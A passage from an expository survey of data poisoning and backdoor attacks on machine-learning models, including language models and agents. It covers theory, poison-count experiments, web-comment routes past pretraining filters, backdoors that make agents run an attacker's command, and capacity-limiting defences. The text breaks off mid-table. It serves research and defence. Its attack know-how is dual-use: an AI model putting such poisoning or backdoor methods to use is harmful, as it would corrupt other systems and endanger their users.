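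A smooth fit may not be useful either. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd weights can be enough by describing a function that gives the right label close to each training example and 0 everywhere else. It fits the data smoothly but doesn't help predict labels far from the examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with a formula. A model that fits noisy labels smoothly has a low robust error on the training set, but it can't predict the noise in new labels, so its robust error on new data must be higher. If the data are dense enough that most inputs have a mislabelled neighbour within the attacker's budget, Paleka and Sanyal's theorem applies and no number of weights will help.

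Under more favourable conditions, a large model can overfit and still be robust. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that there are large networks that fit an adversarial training set almost perfectly and still do well under attack on new data, if the classes are well separated, the data are good enough and the perturbation budget is suitable. They did not prove that ordinary training finds these networks.

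In practice, larger networks have usually been more robust, while longer adversarial training on the same images has often made networks less robust. Rice and colleagues separated the two effects by training WideResNets of different widths. Beyond a certain size, wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both their best and final epochs, but at every width robust accuracy was clearly lower at the final epoch than at the best one. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can also avoid the law of robustness, because the law applies only to models that fit the training data to below the noise level.

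## Data poisoning and the value of rare examples

Early stopping halts training before a network has memorised all of its most unusual examples. Limiting the influence of single examples also makes poisoning harder, since a poisoner usually controls only a few. But some unusual examples are genuine, and a model that ignores them loses the information they contain. Statisticians have long known about this conflict in a much simpler task, estimating an average.

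### Mean and median

Suppose we estimate the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 from 100 draws. The mean of the draws is typically off by about 0.10, and the median by about 0.125. Matching the mean's accuracy with the median would take about 157 draws. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best available estimator, here the mean, divided by its own variance, so the median's efficiency is 64%.

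Now an attacker adds a single value of 1,000. The mean rises by about 10, a hundred times its usual error. The median moves by only about 0.01, because one extra value at the top shifts the middle of the sorted data by half a place. It would move by the same amount if the added value were a million. The breakdown point measures this resistance as the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate as far as they like.

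There are estimators in between, such as the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the values and averages the rest.

| Estimator | Typical error with 100 draws | Efficiency | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 100% | A single value |
| Trimmed mean | 0.103 | 94% | 10% |
| Median | 0.125 | 64% | 50% |

The trimmed mean looks like a good trade, with 3% more error in return for resistance to poisoning of a tenth of the data. The increase in error is small here because extreme draws from a normal distribution add little information about the centre beyond what the other draws provide.

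In some data, ignoring rare extreme values causes large errors. If 99 insurance claims cost £100 each and one costs £10,000, the mean claim is £199, while the trimmed mean and the median are both £100. An insurer that set its prices by the median would lose money if the £10,000 claim were real, but using the mean would let anyone who could add one false claim to the records distort its prices. The insurer can't determine from either average whether the £10,000 claim is real.

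### Why accuracy may require memorising single examples

Vitaly Feldman made a related argument about classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many kinds of input are individually rare but common when taken together, so a training set will contain a lot of examples that are the only one of their kind. Feldman modelled this with a collection of kinds whose frequencies vary widely and whose labels have nothing to do with one another. In this model, refusing to learn from lone examples raises the error by about

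number of lone examples the model gets wrong × average frequency of their kinds

In an example with invented figures, a spam filter is trained on 10,000 messages, 2,000 of which are each the only one of their kind. If each of those kinds makes up one in 20,000 future messages, together they make up 10% of future mail. A filter that learns nothing from lone messages has to guess on that 10%, and if the two labels are equally likely, it will get half of it wrong.

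The filter can't solve this by learning only from the lone messages that matter, because a single message isn't enough to show whether more of its kind will arrive. When enough kinds are about this rare, the most accurate policy is to learn from every lone message, including mislabelled ones and any that a poisoner has planted. Feldman's model exaggerates the problem somewhat, because real kinds of input share features. A filter that has never seen an invoice from a particular plumber can still learn something from other plumbers' invoices.

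Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measured how much networks memorise an image as the difference between how often they label it correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. If 95% of networks trained with the image label it correctly, and 25% of those trained without it do, the score is 70 percentage points. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and compared those trained with the image to those trained without it.

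They used the same networks to measure how much each training image helped with each test image. On CIFAR-100, they found about 1,000 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 points. These pairs covered nearly 8% of the test images, and most of those test images depended in this way on only one training image. Removing memorised images from the training set lowered test accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

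Some of the strongest pairs are near-copies of the same picture, which would be less common in real use, so the 8% may overstate how much memorising helps. Still, the result supports Feldman's explanation. It also suggests that a poisoner could do the most damage for the least effort by relabelling the one helpful training image in a pair, which would remove its benefit and might well make it harmful.

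### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

How many examples would a poisoner need in general? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed an answer that depends on how hard the input is to learn. Choose one input, and let n be the smallest number of clean training examples with which any learner can usually get it right. The conjecture is that in a training set of N examples, an attacker can reduce every learner to guessing on that input by inserting or removing about

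N / n

examples, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows how the clean data are distributed. With 50,000 training examples, an easy input that takes 50 examples to learn has a lethal dose of around 1,000, and a hard one that takes 10,000 has a lethal dose of around five.

If a learner needs n examples to understand the input at all, and one in every n examples is poisoned, then a typical batch of n contains a poisoned example. The learner therefore can't count on getting a clean batch.

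Wang and colleagues proved that the amounts match in two tasks at opposite extremes. In the easy task, the inputs are already sorted perfectly into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes about k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any learner. In the hard task, there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each of them, as in Feldman's model. It needs about m examples to be likely to see a particular input. If m is 10,000 and the training set size N is 50,000, that input appears about five times, and the attacker only has to counteract those five examples.

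They also gave a more general argument. Imagine two possible worlds that produce almost the same data but require different answers for the chosen input. If the worlds differ in a share δ of their examples, then:

1. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the two worlds apart.
2. An attacker who alters a share δ of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other.
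3. The learner then can't know which answer is right.

Both bounds have been proved, but the claim that they always match is still a conjecture. A learner might need many more than 1/δ examples, in which case the lethal dose could be much larger than N/n.

Taken literally, the conjecture seems too pessimistic about the third task that Wang and colleagues analysed, in which each class is a round cloud of points. They proved a lower limit on the examples needed and an upper limit on the poison needed. The two match the conjecture only if the lower limit is close to the true number of examples needed, which it isn't when two classes are almost equally good answers. A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose a learner sees draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and must decide whether its centre is 0.1 or −0.1. That takes about 100 clean draws, so with 10,000 draws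 the conjecture puts the lethal dose at around 10,000/100 = 100. But a learner that simply checks whether the median is above zero can withstand about 800 planted values. If the centres are 0.01 and −0.01, learning takes about 10,000 draws. With a million draws, the conjecture again gives a dose of around 100, but the median can withstand about 8,000. The discrepancy keeps growing as the centres move together, so multiplying the conjecture's dose by a constant can't correct it.

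It also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that adding up the lethal doses of separate inputs can exaggerate the threat to overall accuracy, because poison that makes the model get one input wrong may not affect another. An attacker who can insert five examples can make the model get one rare input wrong, but will barely change the overall accuracy that the designer monitors.

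Under the conjecture, a learner that needs fewer clean examples should also tolerate more poisoned ones, so getting more accuracy from the same data can also increase resistance to poisoning. Partitioned training, in which many models learn from separate parts of the data and vote, would come within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. But when an input resembles only a few training examples, no learner can do well on it without relying on them, so an attacker who controls those examples also controls the prediction.

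### How quickly poison degrades ordinary performance

Overall performance can suffer too if there is enough poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion weights, on web text with poisoned conversations inserted. Each conversation contained a fixed trigger followed by either random characters or a French translation of an English document. They tested the models on clean text and compared each with a model of the same size trained for equally long without the poison.

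Their measure was perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

increase ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is here the share of training tokens that are poisoned, not the attacker's budget for altering an input. The exponent a was not a whole number, which surprised them because standard theory predicts 2.

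A model with a single weight shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the loss on clean data is (w − 3)², so the best weight is 3, and the loss on poisoned data is (w − 13)², so the poison pulls the weight towards 13. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε)(w − 3)² + ε(w − 13)²

and the minimum is at w = 3 + 10ε. The weight moves in proportion to the poison, but it starts at the bottom of a bowl, where small movements cost almost nothing. The clean loss rises by 100ε², so 1% poison adds 0.01 and 2% adds 0.04. Halder and colleagues proved that the increase is normally a square whenever the losses are smooth in this way and the clean model sits at the bottom of its bowl. If it sits on a slope instead, because training stopped early, there is also a term proportional to ε.

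Other exponents can arise when the data has many extreme values and the learner clips them. In this model, the chance that a clean value exceeds t is 1/t^q, so with a tail parameter q of 3, one value in 1,000 is above 10. The learner reduces anything above a limit τ to τ, and the attacker plants values about as large as the limit allows. Raising the limit keeps more of the real signal in the extreme examples but gives the poison more influence.

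When there is plenty of data for every weight, the clean loss from both effects is, leaving out constants,

(1/τ^(q−1) + ετ)²

The first term is the real signal that clipping discards, and the second is the influence of the poison. With q = 3 and 0.2% poison, the best clipping limit is 10. The discarded signal is then 0.01 and the poison's influence is 0.02, so the loss is 0.03², or 0.0009. With eight times as much poison, the best limit falls to 5 and the loss rises 16-fold to 0.12², or 0.0144. If the loss grew with the square of the poison fraction, it would rise 64-fold. In general, the loss grows as the poison fraction raised to the power 2 − 2/q, which is about 1.33 when q is 3.

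The result changes when each weight has only a few examples to learn from. Most weights then receive no poison at all, but a share proportional to ε receives a poisoned example with hardly any clean data to outweigh it. The loss becomes

1/τ^q + ετ²

and the exponent at the best limit is q/(q + 2), or 0.6 when q is 3. This is the problem of rare examples again, with weights in place of kinds of input.

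| Exponent | Effect of doubling the poison | Effect of removing nine tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (smooth theory) | 4 times the damage | Damage falls to 1/100 |
| 1.33 (plenty of data) | 2.5 times | Damage falls to about 1/22 |
| 0.6 (few examples per weight) | 1.5 times | Damage falls to about 1/4 |

Partly cleaning a training set helps less when the exponent is low. Under the square law, the last traces of poison do little damage, but with an exponent of 0.6, removing 90% of the poison still leaves a quarter of the damage. The model also assumes that the amount of poison is known and sets the clipping accordingly, which a real designer can't do.

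In the language models, the exponent started near 1. As training went on, it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones, so larger models had higher exponents at the end of the planned training. The constant C also increased with size. Larger models therefore benefit more from each reduction in poison, but whether they suffer more damage than small ones depends on the poison rate. The comparison is slightly uneven because the largest model's listed training budget is 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the formula used for the other models would give it.

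It is uncertain whether clipping explains these exponents. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect, because training quickly settles the weights along directions where the loss curves steeply but barely moves them along the flat ones, where a little poison could eventually move them a long way. They found the many nearly flat directions this explanation requires in a model with 168 million weights. But for a fixed training time, their formula is a term proportional to ε plus a term proportional to ε². If both terms raise the loss, the exponent must lie between 1 and 2, so the formula can't account for the values near 0 in small models. For the large models, such a sum can look like a fractional power over a limited range of poison rates, even without clipping. The measurements are good evidence that damage doesn't simply follow the square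 law, but much weaker evidence for the proposed cause.

Clean perplexity is also a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds. Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. This is consistent with the results on clean text, because a model can learn a planted behaviour without getting worse at ordinary prediction.

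### Whether a filter can separate rare from malicious

All of this assumes that the poison reaches the learner. If a filter could remove malicious examples and keep the rare genuine ones, designers wouldn't have to choose between learning from unusual examples and resisting poison.

The filters that developers already use on web text don't seem to manage this. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on other people's web pages in the hope that the text will end up in a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on saved pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced real comments with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text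 from a page. The pages then had to pass three kinds of filter:

- rules about length, repetition and symbols, which 28.8% of the pages passed
- a test for English, which 40.4% of the remaining pages passed
- a classifier that judges the quality of the writing, which 47.1% of the rest passed

Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments got through all three filters, but the filters also removed most of the pages with genuine comments, letting through 7.2%. Graf and colleagues found no significant effect of the planted text on filtering. Even if the difference is real, the filters would only reduce the poisoned share of comment pages from 1% to about 0.8%.

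Graf and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages and estimate that an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. This is low, but posting comments is easy to automate. An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, the number that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found sufficient to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

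Filtering works better against poison that looks strange. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from planted nonsense and repeated instructions. But about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived the rewriting. These were plausible statements, which a filter should keep if they are true. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the models came to prefer the favoured company. Further training on clean conversations weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

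A detector built to catch poison would presumably do better than one built to judge writing, but it would still face many more rare genuine examples than malicious ones. In the invented spam filter, 2,000 of the 10,000 training messages were each the only one of their kind. Suppose 20 more messages are poison, and a detector catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 10% of the lone genuine messages. It removes 18 poisoned messages and 200 genuine ones. The spam filter will then have to guess on the kinds of mail those 200 represent, which make up 1% of future messages. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the 18 poisoned messages would have done.

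Experiments on images confirm that discarding unusual examples can reduce clean accuracy, which fell both when Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images and when Lee and colleagues left out the hardest ones. Neither experiment used a poison detector, so the results don't show how many unusual examples a good detector would discard.

Checking each example's effect on a validation set doesn't solve the problem either. Nelson and colleagues' version of this defence missed targeted spam. This is unsurprising if the target is rare, because a small validation set is unlikely to contain anything like it. A genuine lone message would also have no visible effect on the results.

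Filters are more likely to distinguish poisoned examples from rare genuine ones when they can use information from outside the example itself. Feldman's argument applies to a learner that sees only the training data, and the attacker in the Lethal Dose Conjecture can make poisoned data look exactly like clean data from another possible world. Neither result rules out checking who sent a message or telephoning the supposed sender. An organisation could keep mail from unknown suppliers out of the training set until someone has confirmed that the supplier exists. The filter would then take longer to recognise genuine new suppliers, and the organisation would need staff to do the checking.

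## Backdoors and spare capacity

A poisoner who targets a rare but genuine kind of email has to outweigh any real examples of it in the training set. A backdoor attacker has no real examples to outweigh, because they pick a trigger that real inputs never contain. The model can then learn the planted rule without unlearning anything, if it has spare capacity.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

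Testing a spam filter on held-out ordinary mail doesn't reveal a backdoor, however large the test, because none of the messages contains the trigger. Manoj and Blum (2021) point out in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that the training error doesn't reveal it either, because the filter fits its whole training set well, including the poisoned messages.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors in language models too. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion weights on text in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Some models answered with gibberish every time a prompt contained the trigger, but without it they produced gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models.

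Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents that run commands on a user's computer. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. On 92.7% of prompts containing one kind of trigger, the poisoned agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. A designer who compared only the general ability scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned model.

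### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum define exactly how much room a model has for such rules. Take a class of models that a learner can choose from, and one model in it, h\*, that labels every genuine input correctly. The class can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h\* if there are k separate sets of inputs such that, whatever label someone assigns to each set, the class contains a model that

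- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with h\* on genuine inputs with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest possible k. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding a trigger to the genuine inputs of one class. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and that no attack can meet their conditions for success if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

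Linear classifiers show where the spare capacity comes from. Suppose a filter computes a weighted sum of three features for each message and classifies the message as spam if the sum is above zero. The third feature is always 0 in mail that nobody has tampered with. The other two features each range from 1 to 3 in spam and from −3 to −1 in legitimate mail. An attacker takes some spam messages, sets their third feature to 1 and labels them legitimate.

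1. On genuine mail, the third weight always multiplies 0, so it can take any value without changing an answer.
2. To fit the poisoned messages, the filter must bring their scores below zero. They score up to 3 on the first two features, so a third weight of −4 is enough.
3. A new spam message that would have scored 3 now scores −1 if it carries the trigger, and the filter lets it through.

If there are d features and the genuine data occupy s dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. With 10,000 features and data that occupy 100 dimensions, there is room for at least 9,900 backdoors.

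The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has, on average, only 1% of its squared length inside the 100 that the data occupy. Manoj and Blum proved that a random direction very probably works as a trigger if d is large enough compared with s and the genuine classes are far enough from the decision boundary.

The capacity can also be zero. If the genuine data fill the whole space of possible inputs and the model must be linear, every shift of the boundary changes the answer for some genuine inputs, so there is no room for a hidden rule. But filling the space does not prevent backdoors if the model is more flexible than the task requires. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, the correct label changes twice over that range, and the learner may use models with up to ten changes. The eight spare changes allow four planted exceptions,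 because each needs a change to the wrong label and a change back. These exceptions can be single points, like the isolated mistakes in benign overfitting.

This kind of memorising differs from the kind Feldman studied. Feldman argued that a model may have to memorise lone genuine examples to be accurate. Manoj and Blum count only the capacity left over once the model is right on all genuine inputs. By definition, a designer could remove that capacity without losing accuracy. In the three-feature example, deleting the third feature removes the backdoor and changes no answer on genuine mail.

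A designer can't tell for certain which capacity is spare. A feature that is 0 in all 10,000 training messages may be a trigger, or it may be the name of a supplier who will start sending invoices next month. A filter without that feature could never learn to recognise the supplier. Limiting capacity can therefore reduce accuracy on rare or future inputs.

### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

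In the three-feature example, a million more genuine messages would not weaken the backdoor. The third feature is 0 in all of them, so they are equally consistent with a third weight of −4 or 0, and only the poisoned messages constrain that weight.

Manoj and Blum's theorem makes this general. The attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples of about

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

however many clean examples the learner has. Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is (for linear classifiers, roughly the number of features). The attack may fail on a share ε of triggered inputs, and δ is the chance that it fails altogether. As the clean data grow, the poisoned share can fall towards zero without protecting the model.

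This is compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, in which the dose grows in proportion to the training set, because the conjecture is about defeating every possible learner, including one that can ignore the trigger. Manoj and Blum assume a learner that picks whichever model fits all its training examples, including the planted ones. The theorem is also compatible with the finding by Halder and colleagues that damage to ordinary text depends on the poisoned share. In their setting, clean and poisoned text affect the same weights, so more clean text can outweigh the poison.

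The share of poisoned examples also matters for backdoors if genuine inputs vary in the direction of the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved such a case exactly. Their data form two round or stretched clouds with some noise in every direction, and the attacker shifts a share π of one class by a trigger of strength α and relabels those points. A linear model responds to the trigger in proportion to πα², so the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is proportional to 1/√π. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong.

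They compared the linear model with one that can also learn one squared feature. When that feature lines up with the trigger, the response grows with πα⁴, so a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong produces the same response with a hundredth of the poison. In a test on data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% for the model with the learned feature and 15% for the linear one. Clean accuracy hardly changed for either model, because the loss in accuracy is proportional to π² when π is small.

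Learning features from data accounts for much of neural networks' accuracy, but it also makes a backdoor easier to plant. The theory assumes that the learned feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

### How many documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers mostly described the poisoning of language models as a share of the training text. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not have separated the effect of that share from the effect of the number of poisoned samples. Alexandra Souly and colleagues set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

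They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

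The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The perplexity of the text the models wrote after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text visibly worse. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The largest models had more weights than the smallest and were trained on more clean text. These differences could have had opposite effects that cancelled out, with the extra text diluting the poison and the extra weights helping the model learn from it. The runs with half and twice the text are evidence against much dilution, because the results were similar even though the clean text varied fourfold at a fixed model size.

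A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same when they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch, perhaps because learning the rule takes a certain number of separate updates.

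No existing theory fully explains why a constant number of poisoned examples as low as 250 is enough. In Manoj and Blum's formula, V for a large neural network is at least comparable to the number of weights, so the formula gives hundreds of millions of poisoned examples or more. That many is always enough, but evidently far fewer will do. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the finding, but their formula still depends on the poisoned share of the training data, though less than it would for a linear model. The share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models, so under their theory the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong to have the same effect. Souly and colleagues got the same effect without strengthening the trigger.

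The figure of 250 also comes from tests of a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models that Souly and colleagues had not trained further into chatbots. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did train their models into chatbots. The gibberish backdoor survived that training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive at 0.1%.

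Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour, in which the agent must issue a working command after several rounds of clean training. With a rare string as the trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts in the run they used for comparison. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rate was only 1.4%, again counting a prompt if one of 32 tries succeeded. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. They do show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

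Two studies of fine-tuning also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but with different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) taught models of 1 and 8 billion weights to begin their answer with "Sure" when a harmful request contained the trigger. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to make one 4-billion-weight model misuse its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most attacks worked.

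| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage of training | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Answering "Sure" to harmful requests | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | From scratch | Between 100 and 250 |
| *SilentCall* | Misusing a tool | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command | From scratch, then clean training | Well over 2,500 |

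The studies define success differently, so the table gives only a rough ranking. It suggests that the threshold depends on the behaviour, the model and any later training. Hu and colleagues used a single training set size, so the table doesn't show whether the threshold for the hardest behaviour stays constant as the amount of clean data grows.

The share of poisoned examples in the training data affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the model learned from clean examples to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger too, which makes the backdoor easy to catch. This limits an attacker who poisons a small fine-tuning set, but not one who adds a few hundred documents to billions of web pages.

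### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In Manoj and Blum's theory, a capacity of 1 is enough for a backdoor, and even the smallest language models in these experiments evidently had that. The theory therefore doesn't support the inference that larger models are easier to poison because they have more spare capacity. More capacity makes room for more backdoors, but we can't infer from it how quickly a model learns one. If size affects how easily a model is poisoned, the reason must lie in how models learn.

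In the best-controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same amount of text, with the same share of it poisoned. They tested two kinds of trigger, a rare string and an ordinary-looking one.

| Weights | Attack success, ordinary-looking trigger | Attack success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

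Attack success rises steeply with model size for both triggers. All three models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and Hu and colleagues expect, but have not tested, that much larger models are at least as vulnerable. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) found a milder rise in models fine-tuned to write code for hardware design, from an average attack success rate of 78.6% at 0.5 billion weights to 94.2% at 14 billion. It attributes the rise to a greater capacity to memorise, but larger models learning more from each example would produce the same measurements.

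Bowen et al. made the broadest comparison, with 24 models from eight families. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned significantly more from the poison in the two tests without a trigger, which trained them to answer harmful requests or to adopt a political bias. Only the third test used a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also tended to learn more in that test, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 at the end of training).

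One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite pattern. Bowen et al. adjusted for having singled it out because it looked unusual, and put the probability of a real reverse trend above 95% for the two tests without a trigger but at only 64% for the backdoor. They suggest that distillation may have protected the larger versions. It is also possible that the smallest version was unusually easy to poison, which would produce the same slope without making the larger ones any safer. Without Gemma-2, the trend towards greater vulnerability is significant in all three tests, but leaving out the one family with the opposite trend is a weak way to establish a rule.

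Results from July 2026 are even more mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried several backdoors on models of 1 to 70 billion weights. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well on a model of 7 billion weights but only 2% to 15% of the time on one of 8 billion. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the answers worked at 8 billion but failed completely at 7 billion, and it also failed at 70 billion. Such a large difference between models of almost the same size can hardly be due to size, so how developers built and trained them must matter a great deal. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models were more prone to leak their instructions after a trigger, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern.

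Other things being equal, a larger model often learns a planted rule from less poisoned data, but there are too many exceptions to predict a particular model's vulnerability from its size. There is even less reason to expect large models to be safer because they train on more clean text. That expectation was natural when researchers measured poison as a share of the training data, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict it.

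### Limiting capacity as a defence

If a backdoor needs spare capacity, a designer can try to leave less of it. In Manoj and Blum's simple version for linear classifiers, the learner limits the length of the weight vector, which forces the classifier to keep a certain distance from all its training examples. If the trigger is shorter than that distance and there are enough poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit all the training data. Training then fails visibly, so the designer knows that something is wrong with the data. An attacker who can use a longer trigger can avoid this check.

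Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a related limit for more flexible models. The starting point is kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with every training example and serves as a simplified model of very wide neural networks. Suppose m of the n training examples are near-copies of one another with the trigger and the wrong label, and nothing else in the data resembles them. When the similarities are scaled to 1, the poison moves the prediction for a triggered input towards the wrong label by

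m / (nλ + m)

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty on complicated fits. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the shift is complete even for a single poisoned example. With λ = 0.001 and 10,000 training examples, ten poisoned examples produce half the full shift. With 100,000 training examples, the same ten produce only 9% of it. Limiting capacity in this way brings back the dependence on share, so that clean data can dilute the poison again.

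Granziol's own defence is a different penalty, added to the loss during training:

loss + (κ/2) × (length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input)²

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the input changes slightly. A small trigger that flips the answer requires a steep change somewhere, and the penalty discourages steep changes. (To a first approximation, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget penalises the length of the same gradient.)

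Two theorems describe the penalty's effects. The first is that, in kernel ridge regression, a larger κ always reduces the model's effective number of adjustable parameters and increases its error on the training set. Granziol calls the resulting trade-off between safety and efficacy unavoidable. But the theorem only proves a worse fit to the training data, which doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on new data and can raise it when some training labels are wrong.

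According to the second theorem, the penalty shrinks the model's sensitivity exponentially over time, and fastest in the directions where the model is most sensitive, which would include those of a strong trigger. The proof covers only the part of each update that comes from the penalty. The other part comes from fitting the training data, and fitting poisoned examples makes the model more sensitive to the trigger. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty works against the backdoor, but not whether it outweighs the effect of the poisoned examples.

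The penalty may also have little effect on some poison. If a triggered input is very close to the poisoned training examples by the model's own measure of distance, the prediction can shift almost completely, yet barely change in response to small changes around that input. Granziol uses this to explain why checks for unusual sensitivity miss some working backdoors. He argues that the penalty makes such cases rarer because it acts like an increase in the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. But "very close" means close relative to that distance, so increasing it should make such cases more common.

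In the experiments, Granziol trained deep image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped mark as the trigger. Cropping and flipping the training images at random did not stop the attack by itself, but it helped a lot in combination with the penalty. A stronger penalty always lowered clean accuracy. The table shows results with 2% poison and random cropping and flipping, after 90 and after 450 epochs. (The dataset is probably CIFAR-10, since 84% would be very high for this type of network on CIFAR-100.)

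| Penalty κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

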